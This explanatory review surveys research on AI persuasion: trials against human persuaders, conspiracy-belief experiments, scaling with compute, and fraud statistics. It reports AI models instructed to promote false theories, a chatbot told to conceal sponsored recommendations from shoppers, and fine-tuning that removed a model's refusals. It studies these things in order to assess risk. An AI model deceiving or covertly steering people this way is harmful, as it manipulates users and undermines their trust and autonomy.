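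In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version gave similar results, 11.9 and 12.9 points. On average, then, arguing for the truth had no clear advantage. Large changes of mind were more common, however, when the model argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments in favour.

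For the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its case for the theories fell from 23 to 6 per cent, and the average increase in belief fell to 4.6 points. Arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. The increase in belief was smaller partly because the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it argued for the theory as instructed, its effect was only 64 per cent of the standard version's.

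This fits with the finding that people respond to false claims much as they do to true ones. The AI had less evidence to offer because a false theory has fewer true facts in its favour, and participants had not become better at spotting falsehoods. It still had some evidence, and belief rose even in the conversations with the most accurate claims, so an AI that may not lie can still mislead people with true statements.

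The new beliefs were easy to reverse. After the first experiment's corrective conversation, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This happened within minutes, and the correction addressed each false claim individually. Outside an experiment, someone deceived by an AI system would first have to suspect that something needed correcting.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to one of four newer models. The share who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard arguments against it. When told to promote a theory, three of the models raised private belief in it, but none of the three increased supportive posts by clearly more than chance. The fourth model mostly refused to argue for the theories.

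Across all four experiments, AI systems changed people's beliefs more, in both directions, if they trusted AI more, and less if they used AI often. Frequent users may have learned to expect errors, but the researchers did not assign how often people used AI, so these users may also have differed in other ways. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

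### Donations, petitions and purchases

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus people donated, instead of measuring attitudes. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

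The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p compared with the control group, and Claude raised it by 21.3p, a difference of 14.7p. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more. Claude's effect was about three times that of the canvassers, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5p to 11.6p.

Signing a real petition requires people to give their name and email address, which they may care about more than pennies. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for one of eight British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments with 14,779 participants and no human persuaders, these conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points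 compared with a neutral chat.

In the first experiment, how much a version of the AI changed attitudes was almost unrelated to how many signatures it collected (the correlation between the two effects was 0.05). The experiment compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions, so a moderate correlation remains possible. The second experiment gave a similar result. An instruction to give information about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for collecting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing most, by 24 points.

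One explanation is that people often don't need to change their minds to sign a petition. Attitudes shifted most among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased most among people who did. Much of what the AI did was get supporters to act on views they already held, which may involve no deception or error. A high claim density helps to explain AI's lead on attitudes, but it may therefore not predict how well a system gets people to act.

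In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether AI systems could steer shoppers. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue and secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used a search page with the sponsored books near the top chose one 22 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When a chatbot actively recommended the sponsored books, 61 per cent chose one. A chatbot that only listed those books first had little effect, so the increase came from the recommendations.

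A warning and clear "Sponsored" labels reduced the share only to 56 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the share fell to 41 per cent, which was still much higher than with the search page, and only 15 per cent of people noticed any bias.

The sponsored books were picked at random, so they were no worse than the rest, and a reader who followed the recommendation had not necessarily made a mistake. After learning about the sponsorship, only about 5 per cent of the people the chatbot had tried to persuade switched from keeping their book to taking a dollar. It is easier to steer someone between similar books than towards one they would regret buying. The trial compared the chatbot with a search page rather than a human seller, and a good bookseller might have done as well.

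### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the persuadees from the trials against humans. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the proposals again, a median of ten months after their conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

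An effect of 1.9 pp from one short conversation is small, but some effect remained after ten months, which suggests that some people had really changed their minds and had not just given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Most of the change had faded by then, however. A persuader who needs only one decision, such as a signature or a bank transfer, loses nothing if the effect fades afterwards, but one who wants to influence an election months away would probably have to keep talking to people. These trials do not show whether repeated conversations would have a larger effect or whether people would tire of them.

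### Volunteers, strangers and small sums

The AI's lead over humans held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but those subgroups included only people willing to volunteer for such a conversation. A campaign also has to pay to reach its audience, which leaves AI with a useful but modest saving over traditional methods. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

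The conversations were also in writing, which suits an AI system that can produce 294 words per second. People cannot follow speech nearly that fast, so the advantage might shrink in a phone call. Tone of voice or physical presence might also help human persuaders, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video persuaded people only slightly more than text.

Every human persuader in these trials was a stranger to the participants. A doctor who has treated someone for years, or a friend whose judgement has proved good, has a track record that no stranger can build in a quarter of an hour. The AI systems were also unfamiliar to participants, and people who consult the same one every day may come to trust it in a similar way. The trials therefore don't show how an AI that someone has used for years would compare with a trusted friend.

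Finally, the stakes were low. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that donations of less than a pound may reveal little about serious ones, and calls the set-ups contrived. Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general, mainly because its visible effects on the world seem smaller than the experiments would suggest. This judgement does not contradict the experiments, because it covers a much wider set of skills, including mass persuasion and building relationships. The visible effects could also be small because few people have yet had a long conversation with an AI that was trying to persuade them.

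## Trials that compare weaker and stronger AI models

More capable models persuade people more, but the gains so far have been modest, and how developers train and instruct a model has often mattered more than its size. To measure the gain, researchers have to test several models in the same trial, because separate studies differ in too many other ways. In the seven studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, for example, the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models all wrote single messages, while the Claude models all held conversations. Any difference in persuasiveness between them could therefore come from the model, the format or both.

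### Larger models and single messages

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues. The smallest model had 70 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the largest probably had more than 300 billion. The researchers gave all the models with public parameters the same basic training in following instructions, so that differences in that training would not distort the comparison. They then showed each of 25,982 American adults one message or none and asked for their views.

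A message from a model of average size moved people by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need 63 billion more to gain that much, and one with 70 billion would need 630 billion more. The two largest models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not clearly more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters.

Although a curve of this shape keeps rising slowly, the researchers expected persuasiveness to reach a ceiling. They scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. The largest models already had perfect scores, so becoming larger could not help them in this way. Models that often failed at this persuaded nobody, and once the researchers accounted for these scores, size no longer made a clear difference. Message length, moral language and emotional language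 did not predict persuasiveness. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, though, and larger models may differ from smaller ones in ways they did not measure.

The estimated ceiling was about 12 percentage points for models with no special training in persuasion. AI systems averaged 13 points in the trials against human persuaders. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the second suggests that a ceiling for short messages may not apply to conversations.

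### What makes a model more persuasive in conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues then ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) put the number of participants at 76,977 in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. The participants were British and held about 91,000 conversations with 19 models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues.

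The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, reports in *How do AI models persuade?* that larger models were more persuasive when all the models had received the same post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* puts the gain at 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of computation used to train a model.

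Other changes had larger effects. In the table, the last column shows how much extra compute would produce the same gain if the 1.59 pp slope held:

| Change | Gain | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 1.59 pp | 10-fold |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | About 2.2 pp | About 25-fold |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply | 2.32 pp | About 29-fold |
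| A differently post-trained version of GPT-4o | 3.5 pp | About 160-fold |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | Under 1 pp | Under about 4-fold |

The second model in the third row had learned from earlier conversations which replies were likely to persuade people. With that model's help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, became as persuasive as GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore have a highly persuasive system without access to the largest models, and could avoid the safeguards that developers build into those models.

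The two versions of GPT-4o came out seven months apart and were the same size. An update can therefore make a bigger difference to a chatbot's persuasiveness than a hundredfold increase in compute would, and users might not notice.

These gains come from different comparisons, so their sum would not reliably predict their combined effect. The most persuasive combination in the study moved people by 15.9 percentage points, compared with an average of about 9.4. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) puts the largest relative gain from post-training at 51 per cent.

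Not every form of persuasion training works. Dalmiere and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B and had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. They first trained the model on conspiracy websites, after which it no longer refused to write persuasively. Further training on examples of persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations, usually considered a small difference. Final training on pairs of more and less successful arguments added almost nothing. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text in this trial, although it has changed people's views in others, so these effects may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

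### More persuasive and less accurate

In the Levers study, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers used an automated system to rate the accuracy of nearly half a million factual claims, and the average score was 77 out of 100. When GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of changes, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and about six of them (almost 30 per cent) were inaccurate.

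This does not mean that falsehoods persuade people better than facts. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model asked for many facts eventually runs out of good ones and uses worse ones. If he is right, accuracy should fall most for positions with little evidence behind them. Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories fit this explanation, because restricting an AI system to accurate arguments made it much less persuasive when promoting the theories but only slightly less persuasive when arguing against them.

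GPT-4.5 is larger and much newer than GPT-3.5, but a greater share of its claims were inaccurate (more than 30 per cent).

### Seven models from four developers

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven recent models in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. The models argued about whether to raise the American federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees. The researchers compared the share of participants who ended up on the model's side with the share in a control group. A 10-point result means that ten more people in every hundred took that side, which is different from a 10-point shift on an agreement scale.

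In the first experiment, in August 2025, the models gained an average of 20.3 points on immigration, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign video. On the minimum wage, they gained 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the video. The researchers based that estimate on an earlier study because a technical fault stopped the video from playing. The videos lasted less than a minute, while the models typically wrote more than 600 words. The models' lead may partly reflect this extra time and the chance to reply to objections.

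The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and tested xAI's Grok 4 again. These are the gains in points on immigration and the minimum wage:

| Developer | August 2025 | Immigration | Wage | November 2025 | Immigration | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
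| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

Claude came first on both issues in both experiments, and Grok came last in three of the four comparisons. The differences between the Google and OpenAI models were mostly small enough to be due to chance. In the later trials against human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive of the six models they used.

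The newer models did not consistently gain more points than the older ones, but the columns for the two months are not directly comparable. In the first experiment the chatbots always argued for the same side, while in the second each participant was assigned one that disagreed with them. Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it can serve as a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points and Gemini's from 1.4 to 2.9, while OpenAI's model went from 1.0 points behind to 3.8 ahead. The leads also grew on immigration. This suggests that the newer models were somewhat more persuasive, although the estimates are imprecise and the change in participants could have widened the gaps.

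Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that recent gains in general ability have substantially increased political persuasiveness. They base this partly on an earlier study in a similar setting, which found no clear difference between AI and campaign advertising. Their own results also depended heavily on the instructions given to the models. In November, telling the models to use information raised Claude's gain from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5 was therefore the most persuasive of the four models when simply told to persuade, but the least persuasive when given the instruction that had worked best in the Levers study.

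A ranking of developers therefore partly reflects how well their models respond to particular instructions. GPT-5 with the plain instruction often urged people to take specific actions, and conversations with more of this advice had larger effects on attitudes. The researchers did not randomly assign the advice, so models may have offered it more often to people who were already changing their minds.

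In October 2026, Linch pointed out that academic studies lag well behind model releases and may not show everything a model can do. Linch tentatively expects 2026 models to be somewhat more persuasive than earlier ones. The most recent models in the trials against humans included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

### What a thousand times more compute might do

The slope from the Levers study, 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in training compute, allows a rough forecast. If a present model moves people by 10 pp, the predicted effect of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute (three tenfold increases) is 10 + 3 × 1.59, or about 14.8 pp. Doubling the effect to 20 pp would take about two million times as much compute.

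The forecast changes considerably under other assumptions. Gains might flatten, with each tenfold increase adding half as much as the one before. Alternatively, developers might find a new training method that adds 3.5 pp, the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o:

| Assumption | 10 times the compute | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slope stays the same | 11.6 pp | 13.2 pp | 14.8 pp |
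| Each gain is half the one before | 11.6 pp | 12.4 pp | 12.8 pp |
| The slope stays the same and a new method adds 3.5 pp | 15.1 pp | 16.7 pp | 18.3 pp |

If the gains kept halving, more compute would never raise the effect above about 13.2 percentage points. A model with ten times the compute and the new method would be more persuasive than one with 1,000 times the compute without it. Forecasts therefore depend more on discoveries about training, which are hard to predict, than on the size of future models. Better training methods might also increase how much persuasiveness rises with compute, instead of adding a fixed amount.

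Even the first row assumes that a pattern among existing models continues far beyond them. The slope also has a margin of error, and the effect of a small error grows with every tenfold increase. Rand told the news agency AFP that further work could investigate the upper limit of how far AI can change people's minds (*AI chatbots can influence voters*, Vanguard, 2025).

### Why better test scores bring smaller gains in persuasion

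General ability and persuasiveness are only loosely connected, as Grok 4's results show. According to xAI, the model scored 50.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, which was about double the score of an OpenAI model released three months earlier. But it persuaded fewer people than GPT-4.1, an older model, on immigration, and only slightly more on the minimum wage.

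One reason is that a political conversation uses few of the skills that such tests measure. If a weaker model already knows the main arguments about college fees and can express them clearly, a model that can solve graduate physics problems is no better prepared to discuss the subject. Greater ability might help more when the subject is difficult or when a persuader has to plan over several weeks. None of these trials tested that, since each model had only a short exchange with a stranger.

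Persuasion is also harder for a model to practise than mathematics. A computer can check millions of answers to mathematics problems and reward a model for the right ones, but testing whether an argument is persuasive requires people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls persuasion a "fuzzy" task for this reason and asks whether progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to it. The second model in the Levers study can partly substitute for people, because once trained on real conversations it can rate any number of replies. However, its ratings are less reliable than an answer key, and a system could learn to get high ratings without persuading anyone.

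The audience also limits how much a more persuasive model can achieve. In experiments before national elections, chatbots moved people in Canada and Poland about 10 points towards a candidate they opposed, but moved Trump and Harris supporters in the United States less than four. Many Americans had probably already made up their minds about such familiar candidates. If persuasion increases with compute at the rate found in the Levers study, closing a six-point gap would take nearly four tenfold increases in compute.

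### The limits of a 100-point scale

A scale that stops at 100 can understate a strong model's persuasiveness. Suppose half of an audience rates a policy at 30 and the other half at 90. A weak model that moves everyone by 10 points has an average effect of 10. A stronger model that would move everyone by 25 points without the cap raises the first group to 55 but the second only to 100. Its average effect is 17.5 points, so it appears 1.75 times as persuasive as the weak model instead of 2.5 times.

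Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing issues on which opinions are fairly moderate, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the single-message study. The audience in this example could move by at most 40 points on average, far more than the 15.9 pp that the most persuasive system in the Levers study achieved. The end of the scale therefore probably does not explain why effects have stayed as small as they have. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) notes that the researchers also expect psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, and these might apply well before anyone reaches 100.

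Chen and colleagues counted how many people took each side, which distorts the results in a different way. This method counts someone who moves from neutrality to mild support as persuaded, but not someone who moves from strong opposition to neutrality. A model that made many firm opponents less opposed could therefore score lower than one that won mild support from a few undecided people.

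## Fraud complaints and victim surveys: what they can and cannot show about gullibility

Participants in the trials described so far could lose no more than a small bonus, but fraud victims can lose their savings. In the United States, victims can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, or to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, gives figures of 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses.

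These complaint totals are not a reliable measure of how gullible people are. People complain only if they notice a fraud and think it worth reporting, and hardly anyone reports every attempt that failed.

### How a complaint becomes a statistic

The FTC keeps its reports in a database called the Consumer Sentinel Network. Some come from the public through a website and a call centre, and others from nearly 180 contributors, including state attorneys general and companies such as Microsoft and Western Union. The FTC (2025) notes in *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* that Sentinel is not a survey, because people choose whether to file a report and what to include. For instance, only about 45 per cent of the fraud reports from 2024 gave the person's age.

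IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate", assign a crime type and adjust the reported loss. They try to count each loss only once, but someone who files twice may still be counted twice in the complaint total. The complaints are also self-reported.

The two agencies' totals overlap because IC3 passes some of its complaints on to Sentinel. If a man complains to IC3 that he lost $200,000 on a fake investment website, and IC3 shares his complaint, adding the two totals would count his loss twice. The agencies also differ in scope. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, the FBI collects reports of internet-based crime, while the FTC covers consumer scams more broadly.

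Some of the FBI's total has little to do with persuasion. It includes ransomware, in which criminals lock a computer system and demand payment, and thefts of personal data that the owner may have done nothing to cause. The category the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud accounted for 452,868 complaints and $17.697 billion. Even that category includes 89,129 complaints of extortion, whose victims may not have been deceived. For example, a teenager who pays a blackmailer to keep a photograph private may understand the situation.

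The number of complaints can also change even if the amount of fraud does not. According to the FTC, a study by the economists Grosz and Raval found that a redesign of the agency's reporting website substantially increased the number of reports, and that reports from older adults rose most. Someone comparing the totals before and after the redesign could wrongly conclude that older people had become easier to fool.

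The number of fraud reports stayed at about 2.6 million between 2023 and 2024, but the FTC found that the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. That means roughly 290,000 more reports of a loss and about as many fewer reports of a failed attempt. Scams may have become more convincing, but people may also have tired of reporting the ones they saw through, while more of those who lost money came forward. In either year, the share does not measure how often scams succeed, because most people who delete a suspicious message do not report it.

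### Complaints that mention AI

IC3 began tracking AI in 2025, and labelled 22,364 complaints with $893 million in losses as "AI related". These were about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all losses. The FBI applies the label to any complaint in which the information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) calls these complaints "AI-enabled crime", but a complaint can meet the FBI's definition even if the crime didn't involve the use of AI.

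A complaint can mention AI for several reasons. The fraudster may have used a chatbot to write messages or software to imitate a relative's voice, or the victim may wrongly suspect this. The fraudster may also have claimed to be selling AI, such as a program that trades shares at a profit. The program need not exist, so this kind of fraud doesn't require any AI. This last possibility could matter a good deal, because investment complaints made up $632 million of the $893 million.

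The label also misses cases. A victim who spent two months messaging a language model they believed was a woman in Singapore would have no reason to mention AI. The FBI notes that investment scams as a whole cost more than $8 billion, and takes the gap between that figure and the $632 million labelled as AI-related to show that many victims do not realise AI may be involved. Some surely don't, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters did not use AI, so it cannot show how many fraudsters use it.

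Complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of about $40,000, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Much of this difference comes from the type of fraud. At least 19 per cent of the AI complaints concerned investments, compared with 7 per cent of all complaints, and investment frauds cause large losses whether or not the victim mentions AI. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss was about $145,000 for those that mentioned AI and $118,500 overall, a proportionally smaller gap. Even this gap is poor evidence that AI makes fraudsters more persuasive, because the people who mention AI may differ from other victims in wealth or in the kind of investment they wanted.

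IC3 did not use the label in earlier years, so there is no trend to examine yet. A rise in 2026 could come from criminals using AI more, victims becoming more aware of it, or both.

### A few very large losses

In 2024, according to the FTC, 13 per cent of the people who reported losing money to fraud had lost $10,000 or more, and their losses made up 93 per cent of the total reported.

People aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $2.4 billion. Losses of more than $100,000 made up 5 per cent of their loss reports and 68 per cent of the money. These losses averaged roughly $320,000 each and the rest about $7,000, while the median across all their loss reports was $900.

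Very large losses have also grown fastest. These are the numbers of loss reports from older adults:

| Reported loss | 2020 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | 39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | 183% |
| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | 351% |

Total reported losses rose by about 300 per cent over these four years, while the number of older people reporting a loss rose by 59 per cent. Most of the increase came from larger losses per person, so the rise in total losses does not mean that four times as many older people were falling for scams.

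Larger losses could mean that fraudsters have become more persuasive, since it presumably takes more to talk someone out of $300,000 than $300, but the amount also depends on how much money the victim has and how easily they can move it. Between 2020 and 2024, older adults' reported losses through bank transfers rose more than eightfold, and their reported losses through cryptocurrency rose more than twentyfold. A fraudster who takes payment in gift cards has to send the victim from shop to shop, whereas one who takes cryptocurrency can get the whole amount at once. The FTC says that when people move money to "protect" it after a fake security alert, their losses are often limited only by how much money they have.

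Differences in wealth also complicate comparisons between age groups. In the FBI's figures for 2025, the average loss per complaint rises steadily with age, from about $2,100 for people under 20 to $38,500 for people aged 60 and over. But the same mistake that costs a 19-year-old her entire savings of $2,000 may cost a retired couple their pension.

### Correcting for victims who stay silent

Most fraud victims do not complain to any agency. To estimate what victims lose, researchers therefore have to assume what share of losses people report, and their results depend heavily on that assumption.

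The best direct evidence comes from Raval's *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020). Raval took nine cases in which the FTC had acted against a company and had records naming its customers, then looked for each customer in the Sentinel complaint database. He found that 2.0 per cent of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was below $1,000, and 6.7 per cent in cases where it was above that. This method does not rely on people to remember or admit that they were victims, but it covers only schemes that the authorities caught.

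The FTC used these rates to adjust its losses for 2024. If people report 2.0 per cent of the money they lose in small frauds, the $154 million of reported losses under $1,000 represents $154 million ÷ 0.02, or $7.7 billion. Applying 6.7 per cent to everything larger gives a total of $195.9 billion. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, however, so nobody knows whether 6.7 per cent is right for the largest frauds. The FTC therefore made a second estimate, which assumes that people report every loss of $10,000 or more:

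| Size of loss | Reported in 2024 | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.15bn | $7.7bn | $7.7bn |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.79bn | $11.8bn | $11.8bn |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8bn | $176bn | $11.8bn |
| Total | $12.8bn | $196bn | $31bn |

The low estimate of $31 billion and the high estimate of $195.9 billion differ only in their assumptions about how much of the largest losses goes unreported, for which there is no evidence. The low estimate is almost certainly too low, because some people who lose large sums are too ashamed to tell anyone. But the high estimate, which some politicians and journalists quote on its own, assumes that 14 out of every 15 dollars lost in the largest frauds go unreported, even though victims who lose more have a stronger reason to seek help.

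The Consumer Federation of America estimates from the FBI's total of $20.877 billion that the true cost in 2025 was $148.2 billion. It takes its reporting rate from a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, in which about 14 per cent of financial fraud victims had told law enforcement. Dividing 1 by 0.14 gives about 7.1, and the Federation multiplies the FBI's total by that number.

The 14 per cent is a share of victims, but the calculation treats it as a share of dollars lost. The two can be very different. Imagine that 90 victims lost $100 each and ten lost $50,000 each, and that nine of the first group and five of the second reported their losses. Then 14 per cent of victims reported a loss, but they reported $250,900 of the true total of $509,000, or 49 per cent. Multiplying the reported amount by 7.1 would give about $1.8 million, three and a half times the true total.

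The estimate could also be too low. A victim who told the local police counts towards the 14 per cent but may never have filed a complaint with IC3, so the FBI's figures could cover less than 14 per cent of victims. The Consumer Federation calls its multiplier conservative because other studies have found reporting rates of 4 to 5 per cent. However, it applies the multiplier to crimes against companies as well, although the survey asked individuals about financial fraud. Its estimate should be treated as a rough guess at the scale of online crime.

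None of these corrections accounts for people who never find out they were deceived. Someone who gives to a fake charity and receives a thank-you letter has no reason to complain, and would answer "no" if a researcher asked about fraud. The most skilful deceptions are therefore the most likely to be missing from both complaints and surveys. If AI systems made frauds harder to discover, complaints could fall while deception increased.

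### Asking a random sample

A survey of randomly chosen people avoids the bias of counting only those who decide to complain. It can also estimate what share of a population falls victim to fraud in a year, which no complaint database can do. That estimate depends on what the survey counts as fraud.

Two American surveys of 2017 produced very different estimates of how common fraud is. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, 1.25 per cent of people aged 16 and over, about 3 million, had been victims of personal financial fraud in the previous year. The FTC's survey, which Anderson reported in *Mass-Market Consumer Fraud in the United States* (2019), put the share of adults at 15.9 per cent, or 40 million people. The FTC survey covered a much wider range of bad deals, including weight-loss products that did not work as the seller had promised, so its higher figure does not mean that Americans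 were more gullible. Half of the victims in the FTC survey who gave an amount had lost $100 or less, and three quarters $250 or less.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales uses yet another definition of fraud. It estimated about 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, well above the previous year's figure. More than half involved bank or credit accounts, as when a criminal buys something with stolen card details. Many of those victims had not believed anything false and first learned of the crime from a bank statement. A researcher studying gullibility would have to exclude these cases, though a bank or police force would be right to count them.

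These differences make it unwise to compare the countries. The FTC's survey counts Americans who bought a useless diet pill as victims, while the British survey includes people whose card numbers were stolen. A higher rate in one survey is weak evidence that people there are easier to deceive.

Surveys also measure rare, large losses poorly. Suppose one adult in 10,000 loses more than $100,000 in a year. A survey of 20,000 adults would find two such people on average, but by chance it might easily find none or four. Since losses of this size make up most of the money, the estimated national total would vary widely from year to year. A database of a million complaints will contain thousands of these cases, but nobody can say what fraction of all such cases it includes.

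Victims also complain at different rates. Raval found that victims in neighbourhoods with large minority populations were less likely to complain, so they are underrepresented among complainants. An agency that set its priorities by counting complaints would give too little attention to the frauds that affect those neighbourhoods.

### Counting the approaches that fail

Even a perfect count of victims would not show how easy people are to deceive, because it leaves out their exposure to fraud.

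Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, a million each fall for one fraud a year. If everyone received one fraudulent approach that year, one approach in 100 succeeded. If everyone received 100, one in 10,000 succeeded. The number of victims is the same, but in the second case people resisted 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts.

| Approaches per person per year | Total approaches | Victims | Success rate |
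|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 billion | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Anyone with an email address probably receives far more than one fraudulent message a year, so the share of messages that succeed must be low. This fits Mercier's view that people reject most of what strangers try to make them believe. But a low success rate does not make people safe, because sending another message costs almost nothing.

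A success rate of one in 10,000 can also come from two very different populations with about the same number of victims. In one, a million people will fall for the first fraud they meet and the other 99 million never will. In the other, everyone has the same small chance of falling for each fraud, because anyone can be tired, distracted or expecting a parcel when a false delivery notice arrives.

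If automation raised the number of approaches from 100 to 1,000 per person, the two populations would have very different numbers of victims. The first would still have a million, since the vulnerable people were already losing money. In the second, each person's chance of avoiding every fraud would be 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5 per cent, so about 9.5 million people would become victims. Real populations presumably lie in between. This is one reason cheaper AI could greatly increase fraud without being any more persuasive than a human fraudster.

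The complaint data give only a hint of how often people encounter fraud. About 74 per cent of older adults' fraud reports in 2024 described no loss of money. Adjusted for population, older adults filed such reports at a much higher rate than younger adults, and reported losing money at a lower rate. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses, or more inclined to report a fraud that failed, but its figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. The figures do count against the common belief that fraud mainly happens to older people.

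### Why some pitches are absurd

Many people picture a fraud victim as someone who believes an email from a foreign prince offering to share a fortune. The pitch is so well known and implausible that anyone who falls for it seems extremely gullible. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) that the implausibility helps the fraudster.

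Sending the emails takes little effort, but a fraudster may then exchange messages with someone for weeks before that person pays or loses interest. Time spent on people who never pay is wasted. An absurd story discourages these people from replying at all, so most of those who do reply are people who might pay.

Suppose a fraudster sends a million emails, spends $10 worth of work on each person who replies, and takes $2,000 from each victim. With a plausible story, 10,000 people reply and 50 of them pay. With an absurd one, 500 reply and 30 pay.

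| Story | Replies | Victims | Income | Cost of replies | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10,000 | 50 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Absurd | 500 | 30 | $60,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |

The absurd story deceives fewer people but makes much more money. Herley's general rule is that the fraudster should pursue a person only if their chance of paying is greater than the cost of pursuing them divided by the gain from success. In this example, that threshold is 10/2,000, or one in 200. The rarer potential victims are, the more carefully the fraudster has to screen out everyone else.

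Herley's argument is a model, and he did not have fraudsters' accounts to test it against. Some fraudsters may send absurd emails because they write badly or copy what others send. But if he is right, we can learn very little about the average person from ridiculous frauds, because fraudsters write them for 30 people in a million and are happy for everyone else to dismiss them.

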